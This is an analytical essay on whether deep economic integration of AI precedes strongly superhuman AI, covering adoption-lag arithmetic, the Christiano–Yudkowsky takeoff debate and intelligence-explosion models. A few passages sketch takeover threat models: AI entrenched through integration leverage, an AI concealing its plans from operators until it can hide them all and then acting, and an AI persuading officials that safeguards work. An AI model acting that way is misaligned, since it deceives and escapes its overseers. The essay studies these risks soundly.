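# Will AI be deeply integrated into the economy before it is strongly superhuman?

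## The two events and why their order matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of work that used to need a trained person, such as writing software, drafting documents and finding security flaws in computer systems. Businesses, governments and households are using it for more tasks, and the systems are getting better. If use keeps growing for long enough, it will lead to deep integration, in which AI performs most cognitive and operational work and organisations could not quickly go back to doing it without AI. Operational work is the day-to-day running of things, such as taking orders, routing deliveries and paying invoices. Continued improvement in the systems would eventually produce strongly superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither event had happened by December 2026, and either could come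 first.

The order matters because it changes how AI could come to dominate people. If integration comes first, systems no cleverer than a good engineer or accountant could hold great power through integration leverage, meaning that nobody could remove them from their positions without stopping the work. Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI need not surpass humans in every domain to be hard to control; wide deployment, or a connection to consequential decisions, can be enough. If capability comes first, the danger lies more in what a superhuman AI could do from a narrow base, perhaps one company's data centres, while people still run the rest of the economy. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The precautions also differ, since spare human capacity helps most against integration leverage,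 while close watch on the AI companies helps most against a sudden jump in ability. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) treats the capability-first path as unusually dangerous and suggests that people might be able to change the order by speeding up some uses of AI ahead of others.

### Recognising the two events

Superintelligence is fairly easy to define, but it is hard to check whether an AI meets the definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, defines it as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best structural engineers scored 100 points above the median one on some agreed scale, the AI would have to score 200 points above the best, and meet the same ratio in law, chemistry and nearly everything else.

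*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the bar much higher. It requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. A higher bar would be reached later, which leaves more time for integration to come first. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI progress and still disagree about the order because they have different bars in mind. The ratio is closer to the plain meaning of "far better than the best humans", and it is the more useful yardstick here.

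It may be hard to tell when either event has happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates the moment a capability first exists from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. A new capability will probably first exist inside the company that built the system, and laboratory tests may not settle whether it exists yet. Outsiders could therefore date superintelligence too late. They would have a better chance of seeing deep integration as it happened, because it takes place in millions of offices, but only if somebody measured the right thing.

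### From access to dependence

Integration has four levels, and much of the dispute about how far it has gone comes from mixing them up.

Access means that people can use AI if they want to. It can spread very fast. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Occasional use means that a worker asks AI for a draft or an answer, checks it, and carries on with a job that is otherwise unchanged. A firm can count as an AI user if one department uses AI this way for a single function.

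Delegation of whole tasks begins when AI takes a job from instruction to finished result. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) distinguish it from use and from the embedding of AI in recurring processes, and note that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economically significant work. They gathered institutional figures on AI adoption, investment, robots, electricity and jobs, but concede that these do not directly measure full delegation. This gap is serious because headline adoption numbers mostly concern the two lower levels, while the question of order depends on the two upper ones.

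An organisation depends on AI when it could no longer do the work without it in any reasonable time. Delegating work to AI does not automatically create this dependence. A bank that handed its loan reviews to AI last month still has the reviewers and their manuals, but in five years it may have neither. Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise whether people can realistically reverse the arrangement, with replacements available and institutions able to revise it. A right to cancel the AI service at thirty days' notice is of little use to the bank if none of its staff can review a loan.

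In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between adoption, one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion, the wider social process by which its use spreads. A million people or firms could adopt a technology but use it only occasionally, which would fall far short of deep integration. Sarma and colleagues report the same objection from people who expect slow diffusion and consider user sign-ups the wrong benchmark.

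One way to judge whether a sector has reached dependence is a thought experiment that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026. It compares the damage from removing a sector's humans with the damage from removing its AIs instead. The sector reaches adequacy when AIs alone can produce any output at all. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the humans. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the humans left, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer.

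Deep integration is closest to parity, the point at which losing AI would do more harm than losing the staff, though people may still be better at some important subtasks. Cotra's farming example shows that dependence can come much earlier. Without tractors and other machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%; without people, they would fall by 100%. Farms thus depend heavily on machines that cannot farm alone. Offices could come to depend on AI in the same way, long before it could run them by itself. Dependence on AI carries an additional risk because, unlike a tractor, an AI system that approves loans or assigns repair crews makes choices.

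Nobody will empty a sector of its workers to run the experiment, but a smaller version is practical. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human skill alongside AI, supports "fire drills" in which people work without AI. In its simulations, reserving 20% of tasks for people, or one working day in five, preserved 92% more human capability than the baseline when AI capability was 0.9 on the model's scale. In the model, a society that has fully delegated a skill to AI also cannot recover it through policy alone if the AI disappears. These results follow from the model's equations, and the 92% is not a real-world measurement. A drill would also test whether an organization depends on AI. For example, if a hospital that uses AI heavily gets through its AI-free day with tolerable delays, it does not depend on AI.

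### Cognitive work and physical work

By the definition above, a warehouse where AI plans every shipment and people carry the boxes can count as deeply integrated, because it has automated its cognitive and operational work, though not its physical work. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in general robotics out of their forecasts. Cotra treats AI research separately from AI production, by which Cotra means the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on.

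The distinction also affects how much power people have over AI. AI that handles all the paperwork of an electricity company still needs somebody to replace the transformers, which gives people leverage over it. They would lose that leverage over self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this milestone in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, with Cotra thinking it is nearly imminent and Lee thinking it might never happen. Deep integration requires much less than self-sufficiency, so it could come years earlier.

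### The adoption lag and the capability interval

The question of order comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time. Both begin at roughly human-level AI, meaning AI about as good as competent human professionals at most cognitive work, though uneven across tasks. The adoption lag runs from the point at which AI can do most cognitive work to the point at which it actually does most of it. The capability interval runs from roughly human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI. Write L for the lag and C for the interval:

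Integration comes first only if L < C.

People who model AI progress draw a similar distinction. Tom Davidson separates capability takeoff (how fast AI's abilities grow around human level) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, also treats the speed of capability gains and the pace of adoption as separate unknowns, and lists organisational friction, the cost of AI and the difficulty of fitting it into existing systems as factors that could slow adoption.

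The start of the adoption lag is hard to date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that models soon matched industry experts on GDPval, a test OpenAI built from realistic job tasks, yet the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that the test misses much of what jobs involve, in which case the lag has not properly begun. The result could also mean that a long lag is already under way.

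Early use of weaker systems shortens the lag. If firms have already handed AI 40% of their tasks by the time it reaches human level, they have fewer left to hand over than if they have handed it 10%. Some simple numbers illustrate how much this matters, though they are not a forecast.

Suppose adoption follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as few tasks remain. If s is the share of tasks that AI performs and t is time in years, then

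s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k is the speed per year and t₀ is the year in which the share passes 50%. The useful property of this curve is that the odds, s/(1 − s), multiply by the same factor every year: about 1.65 when k is 0.5, and about 4.5 when k is 1.5. Let deep integration mean a share of 80%, which is odds of 4. A share of 10% is odds of 1/9, so the odds have to grow 36-fold, and that takes ln(36)/k years. From 40% they have to grow only sixfold, which takes ln(6)/k years, exactly half as long.

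| Share at human level | Speed k | Years to 80% | If C is 1 year | If C is 3 years | If C is 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 7.2 | Capability first | Capability first | Integration first |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.4 | Capability first | Integration first | Integration first |
| 40% | 0.5 | 3.6 | Capability first | Capability first | Integration first |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 | Capability first | Integration first | Integration first |

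If the interval is one year, strongly superhuman AI comes before deep integration in every case, though by only about ten weeks in the last row. If it is ten years, integration always comes first. If it is three years, the order depends on the speed of adoption. The head start halves the lag but doesn't change the order, because fast adopters finish within three years even without it and slow adopters take longer even with it.

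All three intervals have serious defenders. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive less than a year after coding is fully automated, and a 60% chance that it will arrive within three years. AI may automate coding before most other cognitive work, which would make the capability interval even shorter. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposing view that bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory could delay superintelligence for a decade or more after AI can fully automate research and development.

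The starting share is just as uncertain. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and he expects human-level AI to arrive when AI revenues are well below that. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much work AI does, since cheap AI could do a lot of work for little money, but if he is right, the 10% rows seem more realistic than the 40% rows.

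The arithmetic assumes that the speed k is constant, which may not hold. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems would speed up their own deployment. In that case k would rise as AI improves, and the lag would shrink just as the capability interval is ending. Public opposition or new regulation could instead lower k.

The other is that the curve rises toward 100%. Suppose law and custom reserve 15% of tasks for people. At k = 1.5, the climb from 10% to 80% then takes 3.2 years instead of 2.4, so with a three-year interval, capability now comes first. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses a much lower ceiling. Its speed is a fast 2.0 a year, but it assumes that AI can do between 40% and 80% of all tasks and that firms automate at most 80% of those. That puts the ceiling at about 48% for the midpoint of the range and 64% for the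 top, so the share never reaches 80%. Chen calls the exercise a stress test and counts physical tasks in the total. The range also draws on studies from 2017 and 2023, which assessed AI far weaker than today's. The ceiling is therefore probably too low for cognitive work, but the example still shows that the level at which the curve flattens can matter as much as its steepness.

### The possible outcomes

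The comparison allows for five outcomes.

- Integration comes first. Forethought sketches a version under the name "turbocharged economy": AI drives growth in many sectors, people learn by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability, and the rapid climb to superintelligence starts later.
- Capability comes first. In Forethought's "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid run of self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like the present one. Sarma and colleagues add that outsiders would see little of such a run while it stayed inside the laboratories.
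- Both arrive at about the same time. This could be a coincidence of dates, or one event could pull the other along, as when superhuman systems solve the problems that were holding up their own adoption.
- Different sectors have different orders. Software firms might depend on AI before superintelligence exists, and courts or hospitals only afterwards. A national average would hide this. It would also largely miss another of Forethought's paths, in which AI first becomes part of how people find information and make decisions, since that could give AI great influence while it performed a small share of tasks.
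- One of the events never happens. Integration could stall under a ceiling like Chen's. Or capability could stall while integration carries on, a prospect that Genewein and colleagues call Cognitive Industrialization. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so that a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At such prices firms could automate a great deal of work with AI no better than today's.

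## Arguments about whether weaker AI transforms the economy first

Researchers were arguing about these outcomes long before AI did much paid work. The best-known dispute is between Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that much weaker AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. The two discussed the essay at length in conversations published online (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), and Yudkowsky rejected almost all of it.

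### Christiano's case for large effects first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will therefore have had a very powerful one, probably for years. That AI would be very profitable and change the world nearly as much as its successor. A still weaker one would have come before it, with somewhat smaller effects, and so on back to the present. If so, economic growth will pass through 10% and 30% a year before it goes any higher, and superintelligence will arrive in a world that AI has already transformed.

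Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put growth in 2021 at 3 to 4%, a rate at which doubling takes around twenty years. AI Impacts, a research group, compares this definition with an older scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and a moderate one takes months or years. Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate on that scale.

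The argument that weaker AI will transform the economy first depends on four premises, and its critics attack different ones. Weaker AI has to arrive years before strongly superhuman AI, or it won't have time to transform the economy. AI that is slightly less capable has to be only slightly less useful. Investors have to foresee AI's value and spend heavily on it, so that nobody can leap ahead by pursuing a cheap, neglected line of research. And firms and governments have to allow weaker AI to be put to work.

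Even if all of this holds, AI might not be deeply integrated into the economy, because output could double while most organisations could still manage without AI. Christiano imagines Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20% of the US economy, and says that wide adoption in this sense need not involve many people.

### Permission

Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at its usual pace until a superintelligence kills everyone more or less at once. One reason is that much of the economy needs permission to change. Yudkowsky points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Building rules hold back housing in the same way. An AI clever enough to get around regulators would change the economy, but by then it would be dangerous in itself. On this view, the adoption lag is longer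 than the capability interval, almost regardless of how long that interval is.

Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, chips and mining equipment leave plenty of room for improvement, and that the whole world is unlikely to refuse such improvements. The researcher Carl Shulman gave the fullest answer in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, where he went through the American economy by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law already permits robotic factories, but the limited range of tasks that robots can do cheaply holds them back. Software is worth close to half a trillion, and hardly anyone regulates how firms write it. Finance is worth over a trillion, with room for AI in sales and management. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on an AI's advice and serve many more clients.

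Yudkowsky objected that this argument lists reasons for optimism without accounting for what could go badly wrong. By the same reasoning, he said, one would have expected in early 2020 that some country would let companies build vaccine factories and sell doses well before American regulators approved them. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that historical growth figures already reflect a normal amount of stupidity. He argued that AI would be powerful enough to have very large effects even if stupidity reduced them by the usual amount.

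Shulman's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's about cognitive work. Yudkowsky's objection is strong for housing and drugs but weak for software, sales and bookkeeping, where a firm can use AI without anyone's permission. Deep integration depends mostly on this kind of work.

Yet Shulman expects broadly human-level AI to set off an intelligence explosion in less than a year, after weaker systems have already produced a great deal of economic value. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, likewise guesses that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a year unless people chose to go slower. AI could therefore add trillions of dollars to the economy and still become strongly superhuman before most organisations depended on it.

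### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's other reason is that a steady improvement in design can produce a sudden change in what a machine does. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each causes 0.999 more on average, a single split leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.001 more, the reaction can grow until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to behave the same way, with perhaps a month or an hour between the mediocre version and the great one.

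A gradual gain in ability can also suddenly change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. Once it could hide everything, it might act immediately, and nobody would have seen a smaller version of the act beforehand.

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the chimpanzee, which has nearly all the brain machinery of a human but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so useful abilities should appear as early as they can and grow from there. Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for, because the leap to human abilities still happened, which shows that small changes in a mind's design can bring very wide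 abilities.

That shows such leaps are possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are in an industry full of competitors. Christiano's best argument is that where many companies already spend heavily, they have taken the easy gains. DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a great leap at the board game Go after a large, well-funded team entered a field of small projects. By his reasoning, if somebody builds an AI capable of runaway improvement in a day, somebody else should have built one years earlier that could do it in a month. Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go to the right research. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes at the edge of large fields, and he thinks a trillion dollars of AI research might likewise miss the approach that matters.

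### Gradual progress and sudden growth

AI could also improve steadily and still fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues this by splitting the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. The AI-driven part can grow fast for years while it is too small to noticeably affect total output. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is AI output plus human output.

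Set human output at 1 and hold it there, and let AI output multiply by g every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output starts that year at 1/(g − 2). The four years before then look very different for different values of g:

| Yearly multiple of AI output (g) | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 185% |
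| 3 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12.5% |

In the second row, ordinary growth in human output pushes the increase just past a doubling, so the boundary between slow and fast lies at about a threefold increase a year. In the last row, AI progress is perfectly regular, yet the economy looks normal until the final year. Integration would be just as abrupt, with AI's share of output rising from 11% to 93% in two years.

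When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year, and he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with most of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also listed reasons why real growth would be slower than in the model. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, which raises output early and spreads the change over more years. New computers also take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as much research.

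Christiano also notes, on the other side, that a large share of AI systems might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. If half of all AI output went into AI research, progress would speed up noticeably once that output matched the work of millions of people. Matching the whole human workforce would require output equal to the work of billions. If AI output tripled every year, this thousandfold increase would take more than six years. AI could therefore be speeding up its own development while still doing a tiny part of the world's work.

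### Whether output is worth watching

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that we should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change how things turn out, rather than economic output. That point could come before growth speeds up. To accelerate the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and firms have to design products and build factories. But one very capable AI might be able to steer a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Persuading the people in power that the existing safeguards worked might be enough to bring about the point of no return. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would add nothing to output.

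Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. But the leading countries were already unusual. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly twice the world rate. Kokotajlo conceded that this weakens the example.

The argument does not depend on the example. Faster growth and loss of control require different AI abilities, and the delay between AI gaining those abilities and the effect appearing also differs, so neither is a reliable sign of the other. Kokotajlo accepts that faster growth could come first.

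Output is also a poor guide to integration. A government that replaced its benefits caseworkers with AI might process the same number of claims at a slightly lower cost. The change would add almost nothing to measured growth, but within a few years the government might be unable to pay benefits without AI.

### The work of fitting AI into firms

Weaker AI might fail to transform the economy because fitting it into a firm takes a lot of work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow about 100,000-fold in four years. That would bring a leap as large as the one from GPT-2, which could occasionally write something impressive, to GPT-4, which did very well in school exams. It would also turn chatbots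 into something like a "drop-in remote worker".

To use a chatbot, a firm has to connect it to its records, rewrite procedures around it and check its output. An AI that could do a remote worker's job would start as a new employee does, with a log-in and a manager. If integrating chatbots takes longer than developing AI remote workers, firms will still be integrating the weaker models when the remote workers arrive, and AI use will then jump.

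Suppose an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around today's models, but an AI remote worker that needs three months to settle in will be on sale in two years. If the insurer waits for the AI worker, it finishes in two years and three months instead of three years, and never pays for the rebuilding. A manager who expects this has good reason to wait, which keeps AI use low until the AI worker arrives.

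Christiano would reply that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of AI. Today's systems are slow to deploy and very powerful ones will be quick, so those in between should take an intermediate time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that firms will build around what models can do rather than give up whenever a model doesn't fit a job designed for a person. Early efforts can also speed up later adoption. An insurer that has already organized its records and decided which payments AI may approve can take on an AI remote worker sooner. These replies make a single large jump in AI use less likely, though use could still rise steeply.

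A jump would shorten the adoption lag, but that alone would not put integration first. AI that could take over most office jobs could probably also do much of the work of AI research, which would shorten the capability interval. Christiano accepts that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people could use AI to speed up AI research, held back for unrelated reasons, and then changed their minds.

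### Whether superintelligence needs practice in the economy

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thinks AI may gain its highest abilities through use, whereas in the arguments so far ability comes before use. Patel (2025) argues that people are valuable mainly because they learn on the job, building up context and correcting their own mistakes, and that language models cannot do this. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

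If AI companies solve this problem, copies of one model could work as accountants, editors and engineers and pool what they learn, so that a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It could produce something like a superintelligence quite quickly without further advances in algorithms, in which case integration and superintelligence would arrive at about the same time.

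Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that a data centre full of AI researchers could not reach general superintelligence alone. AI gets good at what it can practise, Tom Reed says, and for most jobs the necessary records do not exist. The internet holds plenty of advice about raising money for a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. More efficient learning doesn't help if there is nothing to learn from. Simulation doesn't help either, because the AI cannot grade itself at a task that it does not yet understand, and because customers' preferences only become known when they choose. An isolated AI would get better and better at its own tests and then fail outside. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.)

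AI clearly does not need to be deployed to become very capable in fields where its work can be checked automatically. In mathematics and programming, for example, it can practise without customers because a computer can check a formal proof or test a program. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Reed expects the same of code, because a program's text is the work itself, not a description of it. Even for code, tests can mislead, because human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test. But code is a large exception, because AI research is mostly code and experiments that a company can run in its own data centres. AI might therefore automate that research with little help from the wider economy, and the disagreement is about what would happen next.

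In a comment on Patel's post, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario argues that automated research would find the way of learning that AI lacks. An advance that seems due in 2032 at the normal pace could then arrive within a year of AI overtaking human programmers. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, sees the gap between AI and human learning as one of degree. He says AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but is improving on both counts. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. He argues that an AI that learned as much per calculation as the best people would therefore be vastly superhuman almost immediately.

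Reed answers that developers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong. Most office work leaves behind emails, accounts and case files, even if they are incomplete, and AI companies already see how an enormous number of customers use their products. They could also buy or start businesses to get more data, as Reed himself suggests.

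Even if AI needs practice in the real world to become superintelligent, it may not need much. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing new. If an economy has 1,000 occupations and AI needs 1,000 copies at work in each, that makes a million AI workers, equal to about 0.6% of the US workforce. Superintelligence could therefore depend on such deployment and still arrive long before AI is deeply integrated into the economy.

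### Observations that would separate the views

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a year of 10% world growth as an early sign that Christiano was right, provided that AI was clearly the cause and the economy was not just recovering from a pandemic. No such year had occurred by December 2026, which is consistent with both Yudkowsky's view and a slow takeoff that has barely begun.

Investment is more informative. In 2021 Christiano estimated spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and predicted that it would rise to trillions, with a scramble to make more chips. Yudkowsky said his own model nearly ruled this out. By 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly on computing, which was far above the 2021 estimate but still well short of trillions.

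Christiano guessed that income from Codex, an early programming assistant from OpenAI, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, reaching at most $320 million after five years. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap. AI programming tools now earn billions of dollars a year, so growth was much faster than Christiano's rough guess, but Yudkowsky's range was too wide for him to deserve much credit.

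Shulman said that a huge, sudden improvement in automated programming or competition mathematics would favour Yudkowsky's view if it came from one group's discovery rather than greater spending. AI has since improved enormously at both, but spending has also grown enormously, and the leading companies have stayed within months of one another. This is closer to what Shulman and Christiano expected.

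If Aschenbrenner's argument is right, business use of AI will rise steeply soon after AI remote workers go on sale, even among firms that have made few preparations. Business use was still rising gradually in late 2026, but this is evidence against the argument only if the systems then on sale were already good enough to count as remote workers.

Success in mathematics and code cannot settle the dispute about practice, because both sides expect it. A better test would be whether an AI could beat the best people at selling, negotiating or running a company when its developers had little data from such work. Nobody had demonstrated such an AI by December 2026. That is only weak evidence for Reed, because Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn office work as well as a person does.

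## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

The length of the capability interval depends largely on how much AI can speed up AI research. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Several researchers have modeled these opposing effects mathematically. Their models allow an interval as short as a few months or longer than ten years, and they help identify the facts that would determine its length.

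### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric report, like Aschenbrenner's later forecast, measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Davidson divided hardware and software research into many tasks and assumed that AI could do more of them as effective compute grew. In the model, this speeds up research, which raises effective compute further, and investors spend more as human-level AI gets closer. A central input is how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much.

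*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that the computing used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply its effect by about 3.6 a year. Together they raise effective compute about 16-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take a little over three years, even if AI did nothing to speed up research. Davidson's median estimate for the step was about three years, with human-level AI arriving around 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data puts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

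Davidson's percentages count the tasks AI could readily do, whether or not anyone uses it for them, so his three-year figure describes capability takeoff. Impact takeoff could lag years behind in banks and hospitals while the research loop ran at full speed, because the loop depends only on AI companies and chip designers using the new systems.

### When research pays for itself

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from AI doing AI research, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reduced the question of whether it would happen to a single number, r.

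Suppose AI does all of a company's research, using a fixed stock of chips. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of research adds more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next round, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4.

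Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that models of this kind treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing on those tasks. Doing one of those tasks better counts as efficiency, though most people wouldn't use the word that way.

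The model starts with an equation for the pace of progress:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doing twice as much research at once produces less than twice the progress, because some of the work is duplicated. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

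Three more symbols describe how better technology feeds back into research. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The last symbol, σ, measures how far plenty of one kind of research work can make up for a shortage of another. At 0 it cannot do so at all, and the model assumes a value below 1. An explosion then requires both of these:

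r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, play the same role as Eth and Davidson's r. The capability returns, r_C, measure how fast AI removes the limit set by tasks that still need people. The smaller of the two eventually determines the pace, however large the other is.

If efficiency alone improves quickly, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and the company has unlimited computing, its human researchers all move to the remaining 10%. Research output can then rise at most tenfold if σ is 0, but about 370-fold if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main estimate, because abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of work on the rest.

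If capability is the only thing that improves quickly, the company runs short of AI labour. It can give AI more kinds of work, but the same chips have to do all of it. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more can at most double its research output, however many tasks AI has learned to do.

### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns, r_E, from two growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while the leading companies' staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r_E is their ratio, 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

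The efficiency figure is an average of four widely different estimates. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth is 0.09 because it includes only improvements that help at any scale, and most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help mainly in large training runs. r_E would be about 1.26 without the fourth estimate and about 0.1 using only that estimate, which is too low for an explosion.

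Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which are automated. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. The time horizon for a 50% chance of success has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and combines that with data on how much work consists of long tasks. The result is r_C = 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

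The data on long tasks are thin, so this result is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli's main estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that only humans can still do. That estimate is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Fitting all 27 tasks longer than one hour lowers r_C to about 1.4. Research projects that take months might follow a different pattern.

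Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs from the plausible range of each estimate. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

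### How fast an explosion would be

An explosion in this sense need not be fast. If AI does practically all the research, no effort is duplicated, and capability is not the obstacle, then each doubling of efficiency multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r_E). The table applies this to Tadepalli's central estimate, the two ends of the interval and the threshold. It assumes the first doubling takes nine months, as it would at the recent pace.

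| Efficiency returns (r_E) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Years for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long | 38 |
| 1.00 | The same | 3.8 |
| 1.07 | 96% as long | 3.4 |
| 2.52 | 66% as long | 1.9 |

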